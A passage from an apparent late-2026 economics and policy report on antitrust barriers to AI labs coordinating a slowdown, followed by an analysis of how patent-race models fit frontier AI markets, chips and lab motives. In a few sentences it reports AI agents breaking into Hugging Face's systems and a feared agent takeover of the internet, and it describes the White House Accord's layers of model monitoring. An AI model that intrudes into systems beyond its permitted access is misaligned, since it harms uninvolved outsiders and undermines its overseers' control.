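- **The labs agree with each other to pause.** This carries the highest risk.

A pause works better if labs notify each other, verify that everyone has stopped and penalize cheating. But those terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

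A pause might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A court that applied this reasoning to the figures in the table would count the customers' losses and ignore the $20 billion of disaster losses avoided. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages, so its lawyers may not want to risk a lawsuit.

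Joint research has more protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The 1984 law first covered research ventures, and Congress later extended it to joint production and to organizations that set standards. Courts must judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. A venture that has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit, instead of three times that amount.

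The Act suits a joint project to develop safety tests. It is little help with pacing, because it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' sales or stop them from doing other research on their own. Calling an agreement a research venture also doesn't make it legal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a research-sharing agreement to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

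Companies that are unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favorable letter makes a lawsuit by the federal government unlikely, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

### European law

The EU's main competition rule, Article 101 of its treaty, lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits. Such an agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint research by competitors qualifies for a simpler exemption if their combined market share is no more than 25%, but the largest labs together might well exceed that limit.

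The European Commission distinguished the three kinds of cooperation in a 2021 case. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted the carmakers' cooperation on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and on developing software together. AI labs that agreed to slow down would have a better argument than the carmakers if the slowdown made their products safer, but they would have to prove that it did.

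### Cooperation that already takes place

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum develops common practices for testing and managing the risks of advanced models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members mostly share information and set standards, and they remain free to decide when to release their models.

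OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, each using its own safety tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. A customer might prefer either behavior, and the comparison gave both labs something to improve. The legal risk was probably low because the models were already on sale, the labs published their findings, and neither promised anything about future releases.

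*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, compared this to airlines, which may share sensitive information for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated again in December on a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography.

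### From a petition to a lawsuit

American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition. The lab employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), therefore carried little antitrust risk. It asked the US government to help develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, not to impose a slowdown. The petition had 1,134 signatures by July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

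That same month, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to give labs some antitrust protection for safety cooperation. Senators also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for labs to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

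Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. He acknowledged that some coordination between labs would be "legally challenging", and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

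Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals that day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Six days later, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly through the public statements of September 12, to slow down, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, but the court had not certified a class by October 3, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine,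 2026).

The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they said similar things or acted alike. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement unless the companies also made private commitments. Altman's remark that OpenAI needn't wait could help the subscribers if "the work" included limits on development, but the phrase could also mean safety testing. Proving harm may be difficult too, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing better models that autumn. The subscribers would need evidence that, without an agreement, those models would have come sooner or been better.

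### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
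2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

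For antitrust purposes, the Accord is an agreement on standards and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. The president's signature may make federal prosecution of those meetings less likely, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act or stop private lawsuits. The Accord's value for safety depends on whether outsiders learn that a company has broken its promise. A lab that secretly breaks its promise faces no fine under the Accord and may gain time on its rivals.

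The administration was much less welcoming when labs asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the labs wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond the waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. The companies also disagreed about whether they needed a waiver, since Lehane had said in September that he didn't expect OpenAI to need one.

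### Limits on capability

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on legislation and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. A binding law would largely solve the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring with each other.

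On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (*The Next Web*, November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens.

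Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at writing software, for instance, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit could therefore change how labs improve their models without slowing them down much.

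If labs agree among themselves not to sell a model above some level of ability, a court could treat the limit as a restriction on output, even if the labs have a better way to measure ability and any lab with good enough safeguards may exceed the limit. The labs would be much safer legally if a government agency set the limit under a law.

### Is the law really in the way?

Those who think existing law is good enough can point out that labs have already shared information about threats and tested each other's models without an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption, though many wanted more guidance from the agencies.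 On this view, the law mainly obstructs agreements between rivals to limit products, and rivals shouldn't be able to approve those for themselves.

Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagreed about how courts should treat safety. One trusted the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, because of the *Professional Engineers* case.

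That disagreement supports the view that uncertainty deters useful work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even clearly beneficial collaboration. A lawful project can still lead to years of litigation, and the subscribers sued within a week of a few public statements. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that new guidelines could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or that Congress could protect such research with an exemption like the one for sharing cybersecurity information.

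Critics of an antitrust exemption worry that the largest labs would use it to protect themselves. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

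Amodei responded to similar criticism in August by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest labs and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue, according to Fortune (2026). If only the leading labs slow down for six months, a follower six months behind can catch up, whereas if every company has to slow down, the leaders keep their lead and avoid the cost of defending it. But exempting followers makes a slowdown less effective once their models become dangerous too.

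The case for a general exemption from competition law is weak. Pooling safety research and testing each other's models are probably lawful already, and clearer guidance could remove much of the remaining doubt. An agreement to slow down faces a serious legal obstacle, but a law that set the limits would remove it without letting rivals decide how much competition customers should have. The drawback is that such a law would take time to pass. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that passing anything on AI soon would be difficult.

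### What evidence would help?

Labs could help show whether antitrust law is blocking safety cooperation by listing the safety projects their lawyers have stopped or delayed. If the list contained many joint tests and warnings about threats, legal uncertainty would be a real problem. If it contained mostly agreements about release dates, the law would be doing roughly what Congress intended. Labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. If the department approved the plan quickly and the labs still didn't go ahead, something other than antitrust law would be stopping them.

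To judge a slowdown, regulators would need to know what labs did with the time. Labs that moved computing power from capability research to safety research would be doing what supporters of pacing want. If labs instead delayed cheaper models, kept prices high and did no more safety work, the slowdown would look like a cartel. Regulators could also check whether smaller firms gained customers or left the market.

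The hardest fact to establish is the size of the danger. In the example at the start of this section, the same agreement harms society if the risk of disaster is 5% and helps it if the risk is 40%. The labs have the best evidence about that risk, but they would profit from the agreement in either case, so regulators would need an estimate from someone who would not profit from it.

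## Which assumptions of the patent race fit frontier AI, and which fail?

The early race models rest on six assumptions about the firms and the prize. Economists chose them to keep the models simple, and none fits frontier AI perfectly. The table shows how well each fits the labs of late 2026 and what changes where it fails.

| Assumption | Fit | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The winner gets an exclusive prize | Poor | The prize is smaller, so firms have less reason to overspend |
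| The race has one finish line | Poor so far, but disputed | An early lead need not decide the outcome |
| Losers get nothing | Poor | Crash programs pay off less often |
| Firms are independent and well funded | Partial | Extra spending may raise chip prices instead of speeding up research |
| Firms only want profit | Partial | Labs may race harder, or less hard, than profit alone would justify |
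| The race doesn't harm outsiders | Very poor | A race that looks too slow may be too fast |

### Can the winner keep the prize to itself?

In a patent race, the winner can stop everyone else from selling the discovery. Google's patent on the transformer has not stopped anyone else from selling transformer models, and patents were a weak form of protection in most industries long before the transformer was invented. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 American industries to rate how well different methods protect an innovation, on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, being ahead of competitors scored 5.4 and patents scored 4.3. For new production processes, the scores were 5.1 and 3.5. Drugs were one of the few industries where patents worked well.

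*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) found a similar pattern in a 1994 survey of almost 1,500 American manufacturing laboratories. Managers thought lead time had effectively protected 53% of their new products, secrecy 51% and patents only 35%.

AI labs also rely on secrecy and lead time. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that most labs published their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT, but competition ended that. Labs now usually hide even how much computing they use to train a model. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in December 2026 that revealing such figures was a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment for the same reason.

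Secrecy protects an AI model less well than it protects a factory process. A chemical company can keep visitors out of its plant, but a lab has to let customers use its model, and rivals can train their own models on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average account had about 670 exchanges, which could look like a busy customer's normal use.

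In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say distillation made the companies' development times much shorter and their training costs lower. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Followers would probably catch up without it, though more slowly, because training methods keep getting cheaper. If American labs blocked distillation and the Chinese labs' lag then grew from six months to a year, that would be much better evidence that distillation matters.

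Knowledge also leaves with staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California, where many leading labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A large company can also hire most of a startup's staff without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its employees as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra list similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai.

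Despite this copying, customers pay much more for the best models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual survey of business spending on AI, estimates that open models account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same businesses, customers pay between five and six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. Part of that premium covers the cost of running larger models. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models. But the gap is large enough to suggest that being ahead is still valuable.

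The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. In an earlier example, a clearly better model was worth an extra $6 billion a year to a lab. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent lead is worth $60 billion, but one that lasts six months is worth only $2.9 billion. Firms in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde would spend far less on the smaller prize. A lab that spends much more than $2.9 billion to get ahead must expect the market to grow quickly or its lead to last longer.

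### Is one company taking over the market?

Korinek and Vipra first examined the market in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30%, and Google received 7%. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat Google's only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

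Korinek and Vipra nevertheless saw reasons to expect concentration. Training costs were growing so quickly that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer companies. Customers might stay with a familiar product, and a lab could use their data to improve its models. The lab with the best internal model might also build the next one faster than its rivals. But the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether revenue or training costs would grow faster.

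Later figures partly support their concern, though they measure different things. Menlo reports each company's share of what businesses spend on access to models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses data from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, to count how many American businesses pay each lab.

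| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model access, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Share of business spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Businesses that pay the company, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not reported |

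Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On Menlo's figures, the score for business spending on models rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in a year. Despite this concentration, OpenAI's early lead didn't protect it. The company that has gained most since 2023 was too small that year to have its own line in Korinek and Vipra's chart.

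Many customers also avoid committing to one lab. Kharazian reports that 56.8% of businesses on Ramp pay for AI. Since 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, at least 28.6% must pay both, which is at least half of those that pay for AI. These customers can move work between models without signing a new contract. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, described a shift toward OpenAI in Ramp's data in August, but by October OpenAI's share of businesses was flat and Anthropic's was rising. The share paying SpaceX's AI business rose fastest that month, from 4.1% to 6.3%.

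Shares may also change quickly because a few customers provide most of the revenue. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, so the ranking could change if a few large companies switched suppliers.

Labs compete on price, but some can resist discounts more easily than others. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was taking a hard line with large customers that had used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to win them over with more flexible terms. A lab in a perfectly competitive market couldn't do this. Still, the average price per million tokens on Ramp fell by 21% in a single month, perhaps partly because customers were moving routine work to cheaper models.

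Goldstein and Salib give another reason to doubt that the leader's advantage will keep growing. User data matters less than it did, because labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. This requires good environments in which a model practices on hard problems and a computer checks its answers, and a lab can build these without having many customers. This weakens the comparison with social networks, but labs with more money still have an advantage because they can afford more environments and chips.

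The market looks more like a contest among a few large firms than a monopoly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, disaster is less likely with fewer firms, so a more concentrated market could be safer even if customers paid more.

### Does the race have a finish line?

The race for the EPO gene ended when Amgen found it, whereas frontier labs release a model, sell it and start work on the next one. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, by Korinek and Vipra's count.

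The labs also earn revenue without waiting for a final discovery. Menlo estimates that every dollar spent on developing models in 2026 is bringing in $1.70 of revenue. Sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. These figures leave out the cost of running the models for customers, so they don't show that the labs are profitable. For the products sold so far, the economic models of repeated innovation fit better than those of a single race. In the repeated-innovation models, the firm that is behind sometimes has more to gain from the next step than the leader.

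Recursive self-improvement could still make the automation of AI research a finish line. Korinek and Vipra thought this could create a large monopoly, as long as further progress didn't become harder too quickly. In November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its rivals may have sped up too.

Outsiders can't easily tell how close any lab is to such a threshold, because the most capable models are unreleased. In December, Anthropic published scores for some of its unreleased models, described in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On an index that combines many tests, its best unreleased model scored 186.3, its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model, but Anthropic had no score for it. The comparison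 somewhat favors Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one.

If automated research is the finish line, the older results become relevant again, including the prediction that a small lead can end a race. A lab that believes in this finish line has a reason to spend far more than its current products justify. Since nobody knows whether it exists, a lab's spending may depend as much on its leaders' beliefs as on its sales.

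### Do losers get nothing?

A lab that comes second keeps its chips, its staff and most of its customers. Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21% to 9%, but Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI grew 5.4 times. If spending on model access grew at the same rate, Google's sales there more than doubled. A lab with spare chips can also rent them to competitors while it tries to catch up, as SpaceX has done.

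This matters a great deal for the earlier example of two drug companies, where a $35 million crash program was a better choice than a $10 million normal one whatever the rival did. Suppose that the winner still gets $100 million but the loser now gets something too:

expected profit = (own discovery rate × 100 + rival's discovery rate × loser's payoff − yearly cost) ÷ (interest rate + both discovery rates)

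If the loser gets more than $40 million, a firm does better with a normal program whatever its rival does. For example, if the loser gets $50 million, each firm expects $59.1 million when both run normal programs, and a firm that switches to a crash program alone expects $56.3 million. If the loser gets between $30 million and $40 million, the race has two equilibria, one slow and one fast.

So a generous second prize can end a wasteful race. Frontier labs keep racing anyway, and two reasons are plausible. The lead may be worth so much that even a large second prize doesn't make up for losing it. Or the labs may believe that whoever automates research first will eventually take everyone else's customers, in which case their present sales are a poor guide to the loser's payoff.

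### Are the labs independent?

Race models assume that a firm can buy a higher discovery rate without making research more expensive for its rivals. But labs buy many of their chips from the same supplier. Nvidia had about 98% of the market for AI chips in data centers in early 2024, according to an estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Google has long designed its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have begun to do so, but AI chips remain scarce.

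When the supply of chips is fixed, racing mainly raises their price. Suppose three labs split 600,000 chips equally at $10,000 per chip per year, so each lab pays $2 billion a year for 200,000 chips. If every lab doubles its budget, the price doubles to $20,000, but each lab still has 200,000 chips and the discovery comes no sooner. The extra $6 billion a year goes from the labs to the chipmaker, so most of the money isn't wasted from society's point of view.

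A fixed chip supply changes two of the earlier results. In Lee and Wilde's race, more spending always brings the discovery forward, and too much spending uses up resources that society could have put to better use. When supply is fixed, neither happens until high prices lead chipmakers to build more factories. Since that takes years, AI may see both a contest over existing chips now and a large expansion of supply later.

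Labs also share investors and cloud providers, and some of these, such as Alphabet, develop competing models. In October 2024, OpenAI asked investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's only cloud provider, could use that position against OpenAI once Microsoft had its own models. OpenAI has since bought computing from several other companies, including Oracle and Amazon, which makes it harder for Microsoft to apply such pressure.

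### Is computing or knowledge the barrier to entry?

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra expected the cost of training to prevent most companies from competing at the frontier. Computing for Google's Gemini Ultra had cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for frontier models had been tripling every year. At that rate, a leading model would have cost about $3.8 billion to train in 2026, and roughly a trillion dollars before long.

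Anthropic's figures suggest that better algorithms produced most of the recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training.

Anthropic rents 220,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they can do 10²⁶ calculations in about 13 days, for roughly $540 million. Even at SpaceX's high prices, that is a seventh of the $3.8 billion that the old trend would imply. Most of Anthropic's training runs would have cost less.

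Some of the gain came from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of three Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text, but whose scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Having $540 million is not enough to build a frontier model. The final training run is only part of the cost, because a lab first has to run many experiments to find out what works. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, points out that Anthropic didn't disclose which new algorithms it used or how much each one contributed. A new company can rent chips, but it has to discover those methods itself or hire people who know them.

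Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how experiments and researchers work together:

speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

The formula counts work done by AI as research labor. It implies that a new lab with researchers as good as the leader's but a tenth of the computing would advance at about 35% of the leader's speed. To keep up, the lab would need 6.6 times as much research labor. The exponents are assumptions, and extra researchers might not help once they are all waiting for chips. Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the company had also increased its computing to match, AI's share would be less than half.

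Kaplan and Tadepalli agree more than they seem to. Better algorithms have become the main source of progress, but labs need a lot of computing to find them. The barrier to entry has therefore moved from the final training run to the research before it. A follower that copies a finding avoids much of that research, which helps explain how labs with far fewer chips can stay only months behind.

Export rules raise the barrier for Chinese labs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). CNAS recommends using such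 controls to limit China's progress while encouraging other countries to buy American AI.

These export rules raise the cost of a Chinese lab's own research, but they don't stop it from learning from published papers or a rival model's answers. The step-by-step model of Aghion and colleagues treats these two routes separately, as research the follower pays for and a chance of copying for free. The rules should therefore slow followers most when they need to find something new, and least when they can learn from an American model that customers are already using.

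Even labs with access to chips may run out of money. A firm in a race model keeps going as long as it expects to profit, but a real company also has to persuade investors to wait. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had stagnant revenue and was forecast to burn $45 billion in cash. Google can pay for its research from advertising profits, so it could outlast a rival with equally good prospects. If investors became nervous, an independent lab might have to drop out of a race it had a good chance of winning.

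### Do labs only want profit?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual corporate structures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money for computing. It capped early investors' profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft could reportedly earn up to 100 times its first $1 billion. A reorganization in October 2025 removed the caps but left the nonprofit in control, with about a quarter of the shares.

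Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it started, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, though the law doesn't make them put that purpose first. As it prepared to go public in 2026, Anthropic sought special voting rights for its seven co-founders, similar to those at the software company Palantir, according to a headline in The Information. Palantir's founders can keep almost half the votes even if they sell most of their shares. Such rights would let Anthropic's founders resist investors' pressure to move faster, but would also make it harder for anyone else to slow the founders down.

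Leaders' choices that put their firms at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence of what they want than a firm's structure, which shows what they are free to do. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that this helps competitors but that shared safety measures are more urgent. Anthropic has also asked for AI laws to cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power at which California's law now applies. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient.

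Each of these choices could also have a commercial explanation. Anthropic may lose little in six weeks when it already has an unreleased model well ahead of its best product. A reputation for safety attracts customers and staff, and rules can be harder on small competitors than on large ones. CNAS describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 after the model found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software. This is stronger evidence of motives other than profit, because Anthropic gave up sales of a model it had already paid for, though releasing it could have exposed the company to lawsuits. But that same year Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, partly because its competitors were not pausing. The labs probably care about more than profit, but competition limits how much profit they will give up.

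Motives other than profit can make a race faster. If a lab's leaders believe that a rival would build dangerous AI, they have a reason to win even when winning isn't profitable. Suppose the drug companies' crash program costs $50 million a year. If both companies care only about money and the loser gets nothing, each does best with a normal program. But if each also considers a rival's victory as bad as losing $40 million, each does best with the crash program, whatever the other does. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more hostility between teams led them to take more risks.

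Governments also have their own motives. CNAS lists a lead over China among America's security interests, alongside preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under control, and acknowledges that these aims can conflict. The American security agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. A government that wants its companies to win may provide cheap capital, chips or protection from foreign rivals, which would make the prize larger or the race cheaper. Governments may also force companies to slow down, a possibility that none of the early models include.

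### Does the race harm anyone else?

Most patent race models assume that an earlier discovery is good for society, so the only question is whether it is worth the extra research. That is reasonable for a cure for anemia, since regulators test a drug before most patients can take it. It fails badly for frontier AI, because AI systems can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in a test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

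A race that would otherwise be too slow can be too fast once possible harm is counted. In the earlier example, three firms raced too slowly for a discovery worth $200 billion to society, though the same pace would have been too fast if the discovery were worth less than about $97 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the $200 billion discovery will cost outsiders $1.5 trillion. Its expected value to society falls to $50 billion, so the race is too fast. If the chance is above about 13%, society would be better off without the discovery.

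In this example, the chance of harm doesn't depend on how fast the firms go. If rushing makes harm more likely, as in the models of racing and safety, the best speed is even lower.

Spillovers can also do harm. Economists usually welcome imitation after a discovery because it spreads the benefits and lowers prices. But a rival that copies a model's ability to find security flaws may not copy its safeguards. Anthropic makes this argument about distilled models. It has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the same concern applies to any lab that publishes its weights, since users can remove the safeguards. The large spillovers that Bloom and colleagues measured are therefore a less reliable reason to want more research when the knowledge is dangerous.

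The 2026 models add a disaster that ends the firms' own profits, which gives each firm some reason to be careful, but they still leave out most of the harm to everyone else. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that could commit to a joint plan would accept a 19% risk of disaster because they consider only their own profits. People who own no shares in either firm would face the same risk and might want the firms to stop much sooner.
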